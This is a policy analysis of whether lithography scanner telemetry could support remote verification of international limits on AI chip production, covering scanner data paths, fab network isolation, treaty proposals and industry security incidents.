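# Isolated chip factories and disconnected lithography scanners as a limit on remote verification

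## What a remote check on a lithography scanner would depend on

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Lithography scanners, which are among a fab's most expensive machines, use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. No fab can make advanced chips without scanners, and only a few companies build them. Scanners would therefore be an obvious thing to watch if a group of governments agreed to limit AI chip production.

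Such an agreement would need a verifier, a body that checks whether the parties comply. The verifier could send inspectors to each fab. It might also do some checks remotely, because scanners record their own use and some automatically send data on their state and use to their maker over a network. This data is called telemetry. No such agreement exists yet, and hardly anyone has written about using scanner telemetry to verify compliance with one.

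### How a scanner prints a chip

A wafer enters the scanner coated with light-sensitive film. The scanner directs light onto a patterned plate, called the mask, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the film. The mask and wafer move during the exposure so that a narrow band of light sweeps across the pattern, which gives the scanner its name. One sweep covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, not much more than a single large AI processor. The machine then steps to the next patch and repeats this until it has covered the wafer.

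After a scanner exposes the pattern for one layer, other machines develop the film, etch the pattern into the material beneath and add new material on top. The wafer then returns to a scanner for the next layer. An advanced processor has several dozen patterned layers, and each takes at least one pass through a scanner. A fab therefore can't produce more finished wafers without more scanner passes, unless it changes its manufacturing process.

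Scanners for advanced chips come in two kinds, which differ in the wavelength of their light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the most capable type use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, hence the name "immersion". Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. The wavelength matters because of a standard rule of optics:

smallest printable feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

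The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k reflects how well the fab has tuned the rest of the process. With k at 0.3, an immersion DUV scanner (aperture 1.35) prints features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure, and a standard EUV scanner (aperture 0.33) prints features of about 12 nanometres. A fab with only DUV machines can print finer features by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

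Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines (Fortune, 2024). The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that the United States and its allies have kept these machines out of China. It slightly overstates the case in saying that modern AI chips require EUV, since it also describes how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, are acquiring older immersion DUV scanners and repurposing them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers of Huawei's AI chip on processes of roughly 7 and 6 nanometres. A verifier that watched only EUV machines would miss all of Huawei's output, though that output is still a fraction of what the American-led industry makes.

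Monitoring DUV machines as well would close that gap, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary industry. The machines also print chips for phones and electric vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

### What the parties would want to learn

At a minimum, a verifier would need to know that a scanner exists and where it is. A list of machines and addresses would show which fabs are capable of advanced work at all. Location is weaker evidence of what a machine is used for, however. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings, so a scanner in one fab can serve a production line in the other.

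The verifier would next want to know whether the scanner is running, and roughly how much. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and each finished wafer needs 20 passes through scanners of that type. If it ran nonstop for a 30-day month, the scanner would make 108,000 passes, enough for 5,400 finished wafers. If the agreement allowed 3,000 wafers a month, an inventory of machines could not show whether the fab was complying, because the fab could comply or cheat with the same scanner. A count of passes would be much better evidence, since 3,000 wafers should take 60,000 passes.

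Even then, the verifier has to trust or check the number of passes per wafer. If the fab declared 30 passes per wafer but used 20, it could make 90,000 passes, report 3,000 wafers and ship 4,500. The problem is worse for DUV, where the number of exposures for a layer depends on how the fab chooses to split the pattern.

An outright halt to production would be much easier to verify than a limit on it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect that rival states could easily confirm a moratorium on new AI chips, because they would only need to establish that production had stopped. They suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring, and rate the technology for verifiably shutting a fab as highly ready. They give only a medium readiness rating to inspections of working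 fabs, for instance to enforce a maximum number of chips. Scanner telemetry would be most useful where a fab may lawfully run but only up to a limit.

### What the published proposals rely on

Monitoring chip production is conceivable because so few facilities do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the number able to work below 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen as of 2023. The most detailed treaty text based on this idea is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article VI would have an international agency monitor AI chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", and track each new chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. The draft counts lithography machines as chip manufacturing equipment, which parties could not sell or transfer without the agency's authorisation. Its notes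 propose EUV machines as one of the first inputs to monitor.

They leave how the agency would monitor a fab to an annex they have not written. They do specify that where monitoring is "not feasible or implemented", production of AI chips halts until the agency declares that acceptable measures are in place.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the approach in a later version of the plan, built around a coalition led by the United States and China. This version would still track new chips through the supply chain so that nobody can smuggle them out of the monitoring system.

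Other authors offer more methods, most of them physical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have chipmakers register their plants with a central verifier and document every transfer of components. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track major parts of the supply chain, including EUV machines. They propose monitoring fabs with inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, all of which they judge feasible in under a year. They leave the details of production tracking to future work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, come closest to using the scanner as a measuring point. Their inspectors would identify a plant's lithography machines to learn what kinds of chip it can make, and would count the machines or measure the floor area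 to put an upper bound on output. The 5,400 in the example above is an upper bound of this kind, and it gives no information about use. They foresee that a fab could evade these checks by concealing some of its manufacturing capacity.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting data on use from chipmakers rather than from the scanners themselves. Under its system of production quotas, companies would log every batch of wafers on a tamper-proof digital ledger, and regulators and international inspection teams would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. The paper also proposes a register of critical equipment, with EUV systems in the top tier. Its section on quotas mentions "real-time monitoring" once, alongside audits and random inspections, without specifying what would be monitored.

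These proposals rely on inspectors, inventories and supply chain records, not scanner telemetry. A wider survey, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories, none of which covers data from chip-making machines. It finds chip production tracking in six proposals, fab inspections in three and export controls on fab equipment in two. The three with fab inspections include the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and should probably also include Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call for on-site inspections of fabs. The eight also include *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), whose six layers of verification concern how data centres use AI chips, a later stage than chip production.

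The closest published idea to scanner telemetry is in an appendix to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which considers how a state might produce AI chips in secret. The state could under-report the output of declared machines, hide extra machines inside a declared fab, or build a secret fab. Against under-reporting, Baker suggests "in-line instrumentation" on the chip-making machines, or on their power systems, to monitor production levels. The verifier would also monitor purchases of materials and shipments leaving the fab. States would declare the existence, location and identifier of every machine that makes advanced AI chips.

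Baker offers all this to show that nuclear methods could carry over, not as a policy recommendation, and the appendix does not specify what the instruments would measure or how the readings would reach the verifier. Baker's instruments would be installed for the treaty, whereas telemetry comes from a system that the vendor, the company that made the tool and usually services it, built for its own purposes. The vendor's system already exists, but it was not designed to withstand an owner who wants to deceive whoever reads its data.

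Taking data from machines in some form could help keep inspection costs down. Baker estimates that inspections for an AI treaty would cost about as much, relative to the world economy, as nuclear inspections do. That estimate assumes that a verifier can check production levels without interrupting the fab, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. Baker warns that costs could be much higher if it can't.

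Experience with other treaties also favours remote methods when an international body does the checking. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Inspectors working for an institution used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one state to another. For AI, the paper recommends continuous monitoring first, with site visits when something looks wrong. Its list of data sources includes "voluntary telemetry", but it does not mention scanners.

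Scanner telemetry could best address the first of Baker's three routes to secret production, in which known fabs make more than they declare. Hidden machines would presumably not report to anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert plant for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity, and they expect that to hold for some years. For now, then, a good part of the risk lies in the known fabs.

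### The record and the route

A remote check needs a record inside the scanner and a route for that record to reach the verifier. A scanner has to measure and control each exposure to print accurately, so it logs its work in normal running, even if no one outside ever sees the log. The route would probably run from the scanner to the fab's own network, then to the vendor, and then to the verifier. The fab controls the start of that route, and some fabs leave no path out or pass on only the data they approve. The vendor would have to agree to share the record with the verifier, or its government would have to compel it to.

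A count of a scanner's passes does not show what the fab printed. The notes to Article VI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledge that some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips. They treat this as a minor problem because a current AI chip can be recognised by its large high-bandwidth memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But the memory is added during packaging, after the scanner has been used, and identifying the circuits requires access to the pattern, which is among the things a chip designer least wants to share. Scanner data would therefore have to be combined with checks later in production.

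If an owner falsifies the record, the verifier still receives data, but the data is wrong. If the route fails, the verifier receives nothing and has to decide what to do without knowing whether the scanner is printing the permitted number of wafers, printing twice as many, or standing idle for maintenance.

Under a rule like the one in Article VI, a fab that the agency cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, so treating a lost signal as an alarm could close one of the few plants in the world that make them. It therefore matters a great deal whether a verifier can treat a lost signal that way and, if so, how often the alarm would be false.

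## How a scanner is connected to its maker, and how a fab cuts the connection

A scanner's data passes through several computers on its way to the scanner's maker, and most of them belong to the fab. ASML began looking for a way to connect to its machines remotely in 1999, according to a short biography of ASML engineer Jurgen Zijlstra on the website of SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association. In 2005 and 2006, Zijlstra introduced ASML's customers to secureWISE, a system from a company then called ILS. secureWISE now belongs to the software company PDF Solutions.

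*A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a set of slides by another ASML engineer, outlines how data goes from the fab into secureWISE and then across a private network called serviceNET to ASML. Gerhardt states that the system supports all of ASML's machines. The slides don't give the number of fabs that keep the connection open, or how much data each fab lets through.

### One message, hop by hop

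When a scanner exposes the last wafer in a carrier, a box that holds 25 wafers, its built-in computer, the controller, logs the event and sends a status message to the fab's host. The host is the computer that assigns jobs to machines and collects the results. The fab chooses which events a machine reports to the host and which details it includes, so it can leave information out of the messages from the start. An operator at the machine can also take it offline, which stops nearly all messages.

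The host stores the message, and the fab uses it to track production. The fab normally has no obligation to pass it on to the vendor. ASML most likely learns of the event from the machine's own log, since Gerhardt lists file downloads, web access, screen sharing and remote commands among ASML's uses of the connection, but no messages from the host. A fab's host can therefore hold a full record of a scanner's work while the vendor has none.

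The log has to cross the fab's internal equipment network to leave the building. *OT Security Guidelines for Semiconductor Device Factories* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), divides a typical chip factory into numbered levels. The machines are in levels 0 to 2, the systems that track production and quality in level 3, and the office computers in levels 4 and 5. A buffer zone separates the factory from the office, and a gateway with a remote-access server connects to the internet. In this scheme the manufacturing department handles security for the production systems and the IT department manages remote access, so someone in IT could close the link without the scanner's operators knowing.

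The fab can also block the log well before it reaches the gateway. *How to Secure a Semiconductor Fab* (Electronic Design, 2026), by an executive at the security company TXOne Networks, recommends splitting the equipment network into zones, including one for lithography, and blocking any traffic between zones that the fab hasn't approved.

The fab can control access most finely in the buffer zone. The most detailed public description of this is Perry (2008), *Data sharing and networking system for integrated remote tool access*, a patent that ILS held. It describes an inventor's design, and a fab's present system may differ. In Perry's design, nobody outside the fab connects to a machine directly. An administrator at the fab creates a "session", which sets who may take part, which machines they may reach and what they may do. A log file goes first to a staging area, a secure server inside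 the fab, and only then to the vendor. The administrator can hide files by name or location and can limit transfers to certain times, which delays the data.

Perry's system can also alter the data. In one example, a filter shows a user a machine's temperature only when it exceeds 50 degrees. In another, the user sees only "high" or "low". Filters can stop a vendor from combining data from several machines, and the system can store averages in place of the readings. A similar filter on a scanner could pass on fault codes and remove wafer counts, so the vendor could still repair the machine but a verifier would learn nothing about its output.

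The current product keeps much of this structure. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE* describes a server at each fab that checks users' identities and permissions, records what they do, and checks every file sent in either direction for viruses. If the check flags a log file, the server quarantines it and the vendor does not receive it.

Data that gets through enters serviceNET, a subscriber-only network that PDF Solutions runs through hubs in several regions. The fab can no longer edit the data, but it can still close its end of the link. The data now depends on a third party, and a failure at one hub could cut off several fabs at once. From serviceNET the data goes to the vendor's service centre and then to the verifier, unless the fab lets the verifier read it earlier on the route.

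### The messaging standard and its offline state

A fab buys machines from many companies, and its host has to work with all of them. SEMI therefore publishes common standards, which the industry calls SECS/GEM. SECS-II defines the messages, and GEM, the Generic Equipment Model, defines how a machine must behave when it exchanges them with a host. SEMI first published GEM in 1993 and lists a July 2025 revision as the current one (SEMI, 2025). GEM covers the link between a machine and its host, not the link to the vendor.

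*SECS/GEM Terminology*, a glossary from the software firm Cimetrix, says that a host can communicate with many machines, but each machine can communicate with only one host. On that definition, a verifier couldn't simply attach its own computer as a second host. It would need data from the fab's host or access to another port on the machine.

GEM gives every machine a control state, which determines whether the host or the operator is in charge. PDF Solutions describes three states. In the remote state, the host can start jobs and send other commands. In the local state, the operator runs the machine, and the host can't start or stop processing but still has full access to the machine's data. In the offline state, the operator has complete control, and the machine accepts little from the host beyond messages to establish contact.

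The operator has more control over these states than the host does. Every GEM machine must have a switch that takes it offline, often just a button on the screen, and the host can't bring the machine back online after the operator has used it. If the host requested that the machine go offline, it can also request that the machine return. The fab can also set the machine to start up offline.

A scanner could in principle keep printing while offline, since the operator still controls it. The host would receive no reports of those wafers, but the scanner's own log would presumably still record them.

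An offline machine can still have a working link to its host and respond when the host tries to establish contact. secsgem-docs' *Communication State Model*, which documents how software should apply the standard, distinguishes a machine on which someone has disabled communication from one that is ready to communicate but has no contact with its host. The fab's own staff can therefore often tell a deliberate choice from a fault, but the vendor can't because it doesn't see these exchanges.

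GEM also lets a machine store messages while its link to the host is down, which engineers call spooling. The machine saves the messages in memory that survives a power cut, and the host requests them once the link returns. The host can switch spooling off or delete the stored messages. PDF Solutions explains that spooling is optional and advises leaving it off until the host's software can handle it properly.

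The required storage is also small. A machine that offers spooling must be able to hold the messages from at least one processing cycle. If a cycle means one carrier of 25 wafers, a scanner exposing 150 wafers an hour finishes it in 10 minutes. Many machines surely store more, but the storage can still fill up, and secsgem-docs' *Spooling State Model* includes a separate state for full storage. A Mitsubishi manual, *Spool common settings*, describes settings that let the user cap the number of stored messages and choose what happens when the machine exceeds the cap.

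More importantly, spooling under GEM covers only a failed link, and a machine stores no messages while it is offline. Some products offer more. *Spooled message sending*, a page on Mitsubishi's non-GEM mode, mentions an optional setting for spooling while offline. In general, though, a verifier could use stored messages to fill the gap left by a short network fault, but not to reconstruct a long gap in messages or a period of offline printing. The scanner's own log would be a better source for both.

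Another weakness of host messages as evidence is that they don't prove where they came from. HSMS, the protocol that carries them over the fab's network, has no built-in way for a machine and a host to verify each other's identity. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026) reports that a task force is working on this. Until fabs adopt its solution, a verifier reading these messages would have to trust that the fab's network had delivered them from a real scanner.

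### Four arrangements

Fabs and vendors can exchange data in four main ways, and only continuous reporting creates a signal whose loss someone could notice promptly.

Under continuous reporting, data leaves the fab on a schedule without anyone requesting it. Gerhardt writes that lithography machines need round-the-clock performance monitoring, and lists scheduled downloads and automated monitoring among the uses of ASML's connection. TU Eindhoven's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML*, a student project page, describes ASML collecting event logs from thousands of machines and diagnosing failures in near real time. Some data is collected less often. For example, PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* advertises daily collection of log files from all of a vendor's machines worldwide.

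How soon a verifier could notice missing telemetry depends on the reporting schedule. It would take about an hour at most if reports come hourly, but could take a day if files come daily. In a day, the scanner in the earlier illustration, which made 150 passes an hour and needed 20 for each finished wafer, would make 3,600 passes, enough for 180 finished wafers.

Other fabs open a session when they need help and close it afterwards. Electronic Design recommends giving vendors credentials that expire when the maintenance window ends. Perry's design also requires an operator at the machine to give final approval before a remote engineer can control it. ASML has tried a version of this with cameras. On 20 March 2020, an engineer at a customer's site used an augmented-reality headset to complete a service job while distant colleagues watched, according to ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue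 during the coronavirus pandemic*. Customers had been reluctant to allow cameras in their fabs, Electronics360 reports, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries was the first to let ASML use them.

If the scanner is connected only for repair sessions, no data is expected between repairs, so a lack of data does not indicate that anything has changed. The fab's server may stay linked to serviceNET all the time, but that would show only that the server is running.

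It is hard to tell from public figures how many connected fabs report continuously. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* claims that nearly all 300-millimetre wafer fabs are connected, but some might use the connection only for occasional remote sessions. The Global Semiconductor Alliance's *Trusted Access* (2026), a survey of chipmakers and equipment firms, found that 93% used remote connections for troubleshooting and 71% for monitoring equipment performance, which suggests that some use them only for troubleshooting. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 15, and the survey's co-author, Capgemini, sells a remote-access product.

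Where a fab allows no network connection, a visiting engineer may be able to carry data out on a laptop or portable drive. Electronic Design notes that portable media remain common for updating disconnected or old machines, and recommends that fabs check every drive at a dedicated kiosk. These updates go into the fab, but an engineer could carry log files out under the same controls if the fab agreed. But the data would arrive late. If the engineer came every 90 days, the scanner in the illustration could make 324,000 passes between visits, enough for 16,200 finished wafers when only 9,000 were permitted. A verifier would notice a missed visit, but would learn of the overproduction only when someone read the log.

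In the last arrangement, no data leaves. An example would be an old machine that still runs Windows 2000 and has no network connection. Staff update it from a portable drive or at its console, and if the fab forbids engineers to copy anything, the record stays inside the machine. Because the vendor normally receives nothing, it cannot notice when something unusual happens.

People in the industry may call a fab "isolated" under any arrangement except continuous reporting, but an air gap and a filtered connection differ in an important way. With an air gap, no network path exists between the machine and the outside world, so either engineers carry data out by hand or no data leaves. A filtered connection passes only what the fab approves, when the fab approves it. A fab that opens sessions on request has a filtered connection, and so does one that reports continuously through the kind of buffer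 zone Perry describes.

A scanner behind an air gap can still exchange messages with the fab's host all day, as long as nothing links the fab's network to the outside. The difference between an air gap and a filtered connection matters most when a fab has to start reporting. An administrator might only need to change a few permissions on a filtered connection, whereas an air-gapped fab would have to install and secure a link, and probably debate it internally first. An agreement that required continuous telemetry would therefore be much harder for some fabs to comply with than for others.

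### Four causes of the same silence

If a scanner stops sending its usual reports to its vendor, the cause could be any of the four in this table. The last column assumes that the log is accurate and that someone eventually reads it.

| Cause | Could the scanner be printing? | What the fab's staff could find | What the scanner's log would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link down | Yes | A network or server fault | Ordinary work during the silence |
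| Link closed by policy | Yes | A changed rule or an expired permission | Ordinary work during the silence |
| Machine switched off | No | A machine without power | A gap, then a restart |
| Machine moved | Not in transit, but possibly afterwards | An empty space on the fab floor | A gap, then installation and calibration |

The fab's own host faces a similar problem when it loses contact with a machine. An older edition of the GEM standard, SEMI (2003), notes that a loss of communications has many possible causes and that the machine may have continued processing during the loss. It therefore requires a formal exchange of messages when contact returns, which warns the host to check the machine's state. The host can then query the machine directly and staff can inspect it in person, but a vendor on another continent can do neither unless the fab cooperates.

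If a vendor loses contact with every machine in a fab at the same moment, the fault is probably in something they share, such as the remote-access server. If it loses contact with only one, the cause is more likely to be in that machine. But PDF Solutions states that fab administrators can limit access to each piece of equipment separately, so a fab that cut the connection on purpose could produce either pattern.

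A closed link also does not always reflect the fab's own policy. The vendor or its government might have closed it, in which case a verifier would have to learn the reason from the vendor.

### Data out, commands in

Telemetry only has to travel out of the fab. Vendors also want remote access to the machine so that they can change settings, install software or operate it, and the same connection often serves both purposes.

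SECS-II messages between a machine and its host carry event reports, status updates and commands, as SEMI explains in a history of the standards. The host can read and change the values that govern the machine's behaviour. GEM's local state lets data through and blocks the commands that would start or stop a job, but the machine's software enforces this block, and the cable and protocol stay the same.

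The vendor's link has the same property. By Gerhardt's account, ASML can use secureWISE to download files, view a machine's screen and send authorised commands to the equipment. With the operator's approval, it can also control the screen. In Perry's design, a view-only session is "passive" and one that allows control is "active", and the fab's administrator chooses between them when setting up the session. File transfer also works in both directions, with logs coming out and software updates going in. Perry's system keeps the old version of any file it replaces so that the fab can restore it.

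A connection meant for data can often carry commands too, because ordinary network protocols need traffic in both directions even to move a file one way. The vendor's computer has to request the download and then confirm that each part has arrived. Once the fab's firewall allows this exchange, software permissions determine what else can enter. A wrong permission or a software flaw could let someone who should only be reading data take control.

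SEMI's newer Equipment Data Acquisition standards, also called "Interface A", give data collection its own interface, separate from the one the host uses to control the machine, and require any computer that connects to prove its identity first. This interface would suit a verifier better than a second host would, but it still runs over a two-way network, so a fab would have to trust the software to keep intruders out.

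A fab with no production to hide may still want to keep outside commands from reaching its machines. If it does this by closing a connection that also carries telemetry, the telemetry stops too. A one-way gateway, whose hardware can send data but not receive it, would let the fab block every command and keep reporting.

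## Why fabs isolate their tools, and how many really do

Fabs restrict vendors' connections to block outside commands to their machines, protect process secrets, and keep out malicious software. Court rulings and company accounts document cases of leaked secrets and malware infections, but the evidence that a vendor could shut down a scanner remotely comes mostly from anonymous sources.

### Process secrets

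A fab's recipes, the settings its machines use to process each wafer, are some of its most valuable information. A scanner's recipe includes the dose of light, the focus, the shape of the beam that strikes the mask, and the small corrections that align each layer with the one beneath. Engineers can spend years tuning these settings to print finer features with the same machine, and a competitor with a copy could skip much of that work.

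The logs can reveal sensitive information even without the recipe. The number of exposures per layer shows how the fab splits its hardest patterns. Fabs strip and re-expose wafers when they find a printing error, so if many wafers go through the same step twice, the process probably has problems. Job names may identify customers. Even a count of passes is sensitive, because a rival could use it to estimate the fab's output, just as a verifier would.

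Vendors are a particular worry because they also serve the fab's competitors. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026), which summarises a talk by the New York research organisation NY CREATES, lists equipment telemetry as sensitive data alongside recipes and yield models, and describes vendor access as one of the highest-risk points. ASML says it can't access its customers' proprietary data, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times. But Gerhardt lists "manufacturing and yield optimization" among ASML's uses of equipment data, and ASML probably couldn't help with yield without learning something about the process. Both statements could be true if customers choose which data to release.

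The best documented recent leak from a chipmaker to a vendor involves Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of machines that coat, etch and clean wafers. It supplies Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and TSMC's rivals Samsung and Intel. Customers choose to share a lot with it, and its chief executive has said that the company sees their technology plans for the next ten years (Mochizuki and Wu 2025, *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan’s Tokyo Electron on hot seat*).

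By August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors had arrested six people over the suspected theft of TSMC's secrets. One was Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit, which fired an employee over the case. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), prosecutors said that Chen had repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information between late 2023 and mid-2025, including trade secrets about etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more orders for TSMC's advanced production lines.

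The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) that TSMC engineers opened internal files on their work laptops and Chen photographed the screens with a phone. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, lacked permission to use the database and logged in with an unwitting colleague's account.

In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and two other TSMC engineers to three and two. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit NT$150 million (about $5 million), but let the unit avoid the fine by paying NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July, and the sentences are now final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

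The court found that Chen Li-ming had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*, and that Tokyo Electron had failed to supervise its staff properly. It did not find that the company had ordered the theft, but investigators found TSMC's secrets in the company's cloud storage, including material on processes below 14 nanometres. After the first indictments, Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties.

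The case gives fabs good reason to worry about what a vendor's employees might do with process data, but less reason to cut remote connections, since the thieves used phones and a borrowed password. TSMC and Tokyo Electron continued to do business, and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that Tokyo Electron was still a very good supplier (Taiwan's Central News Agency, *員工涉2奈米洩密案落幕 魏哲家：TEL仍是相當好供應商*, 2026).

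### Malware

Chipmaking machines are hard to defend against malicious software because they outlast their operating systems. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (LaPedus, 2020) reports TSMC's estimate that a large chipmaker might have 1,500 machines from 75 vendors, some with as many as eight computers inside. The operating systems on those computers last four to six years on average. Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, said machines last three or four times as long, which would mean roughly 12 to 24 years. If a fab can't update a machine, it has to control what reaches the machine instead.

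On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to disrupt computers and machines at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake in installing software for a new machine, which let the virus spread once staff connected the machine to the company's network. In its annual report, TSMC added that the machine had arrived with the malware on it and that the company's firewalls had failed to contain the spread. According to Fortune (2018), this was the first time a virus had brought down a TSMC facility.

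By the afternoon of 5 August, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected machines and expected to recover the rest the next day, so the disruption lasted about three days. TSMC first estimated that the virus would reduce its revenue for the quarter by about 3%, and later recorded a loss of NT$2,596 million ($85 million). *Current Security Challenges in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Effective Countermeasures*, by Hagiwara Solutions, which sells malware scanners, gives a much higher figure of about $250 million. That is roughly 3% of TSMC's quarterly revenue at the time, so it probably measures delayed sales, which TSMC expected to recover in the next quarter.

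An air gap between the fab and the outside world wouldn't have prevented this infection, because the malware came in with the machine. Stronger barriers inside the fab might have contained it. TSMC responded by introducing an automated system to stop staff from installing unprotected machines, and by strengthening the firewalls and network controls that separate machines and fabs from one another.

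Remote connections can expose fabs to attack. Participants at an industry conference described attackers who entered fab systems through compromised vendor accounts, and insecure maintenance channels that exposed machines' controls. SEMI's *Breaking Point* (2026), which summarises the discussion, does not name the fabs or give details. Ransomware halted production at the German chipmaker X-Fab in July 2020, and an attack two months later disrupted Tower Semiconductor for about four days, but LaPedus does not report how the attackers got in.

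### A reported remote shut-off

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. These sources said that ASML could shut the machines off remotely, as part of the regular servicing and updates they need, and that it had reassured Dutch officials about this in a meeting. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

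The article didn't explain how the shut-off would work. ASML might send a command over its service connection, or the machine might stop if it went too long without an update or a renewed licence. An owner who wanted to keep a scanner running against ASML's wishes could block a command by unplugging the network cable. If the machine depended on regular contact, though, disconnecting it from the network would not help and might even trigger the shut-off. Bloomberg's sources didn't say whether ASML could reverse a shut-off, or whether someone in the fab would have to approve one. Gerhardt's slides mention operator approval for remote control of a machine's screen, but not for the separate function that sends "authorized commands".

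The article was also unclear about who could use the capability. It said both companies had ways to disable the machines but described only ASML's. It did not mention DUV scanners, which would matter more to Chinese fabs.

A special shut-off may not be needed. The same sources said EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. In 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable", but did not explain how.

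A fab could act on the report without knowing whether it is accurate. If its managers think a foreign vendor might disable their scanners in a crisis, they have a reason to restrict the connection beforehand. This motive is a problem for a verifier because the fab would be most likely to cut the connection when relations between the parties were worst, and could do so without having made any undeclared chips. No chipmaker appears to have said publicly that it disconnected a scanner because of the report.

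### How fabs restrict access

Intel engineer Ryan Bond told LaPedus that every fab sets its own rules for vendors. Many chipmakers ban USB memory sticks, and many fabs and mask shops ban phones and other devices that can communicate. Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the chip software company D2S, said the bans make it harder to service machines and consult outside experts but are necessary for security. Where USB sticks are banned, an engineer may also need special permission to carry a log out on a drive, which limits this alternative to a live connection.

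Most fabs also restrict what a machine can reach over the network. Fujimura said that the equipment network is often physically separate from any computer with access to the office network or the outside world. This would be an air gap if nothing bridged the two networks. Other fabs allow connections through a controlled server, where staff can supervise the vendor's sessions and review files before releasing them.

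Such supervision is often weaker in practice than on paper. The speakers from NY CREATES warned that vendors often have more access than they need and that fabs often can't see much of what vendors do with it. They also said many fabs lack an accurate map of where their sensitive data is stored and who can reach it. A fab without such a map can't be sure what a log file would reveal, and may find it easier to block the whole file than to work out which parts are safe to send.

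TSMC also requires service providers by contract to follow its confidentiality and security rules, but it warned investors in its 2018 annual report that it could not guarantee they would comply.

Since 2022, SEMI has published several security standards for fab equipment. SEMI standards are voluntary, but chipmakers can require compliance when they buy machines, and Hagiwara writes that many leading fabs do. Three of the standards bear on remote access:

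- **E187** sets a security baseline for new machines. TSMC and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute led the work on it. It covers operating systems, network security, protection of the machine's computers and security monitoring. LaPedus gives the example of avoiding network ports that attackers commonly exploit.
- **E188** aims to keep malware out when vendors deliver or service a machine. Intel and Cimetrix led the work on it. It calls for malware scans before shipment and covers file transfers, software patches and replacement parts. By Hagiwara's account, it also requires checks before and after maintenance, scans of portable drives, and records of those checks.
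- **E191** covers reporting. It defines how a machine should report the security status of its computers, such as their operating systems and software versions, to the fab.

None of the three standards requires or forbids connecting a fab's machines to a vendor. They also don't require anyone to share production data or prove that a wafer count is genuine. E187 does nothing by itself for the thousands of older machines already in use. E191 would be the most useful to a verifier because its reports could reveal changes to a scanner's software, but the reports go to the fab, which would have to agree to share them.

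E188 could help in a different way if a fab keeps records of every scan before and after maintenance. A verifier could check those records against the vendor's service records. A visit that appears in only one set would be worth investigating, although the fab controls its own records and could leave a visit out.

### How many machines report

Fabs have a strong financial reason to allow some remote access. ASML's *Customer Support* puts the cost of an idle machine at thousands of euros per minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, a fab that waited a day for a specialist to arrive would lose €1.44 million, while a remote engineer might find the fault within an hour.

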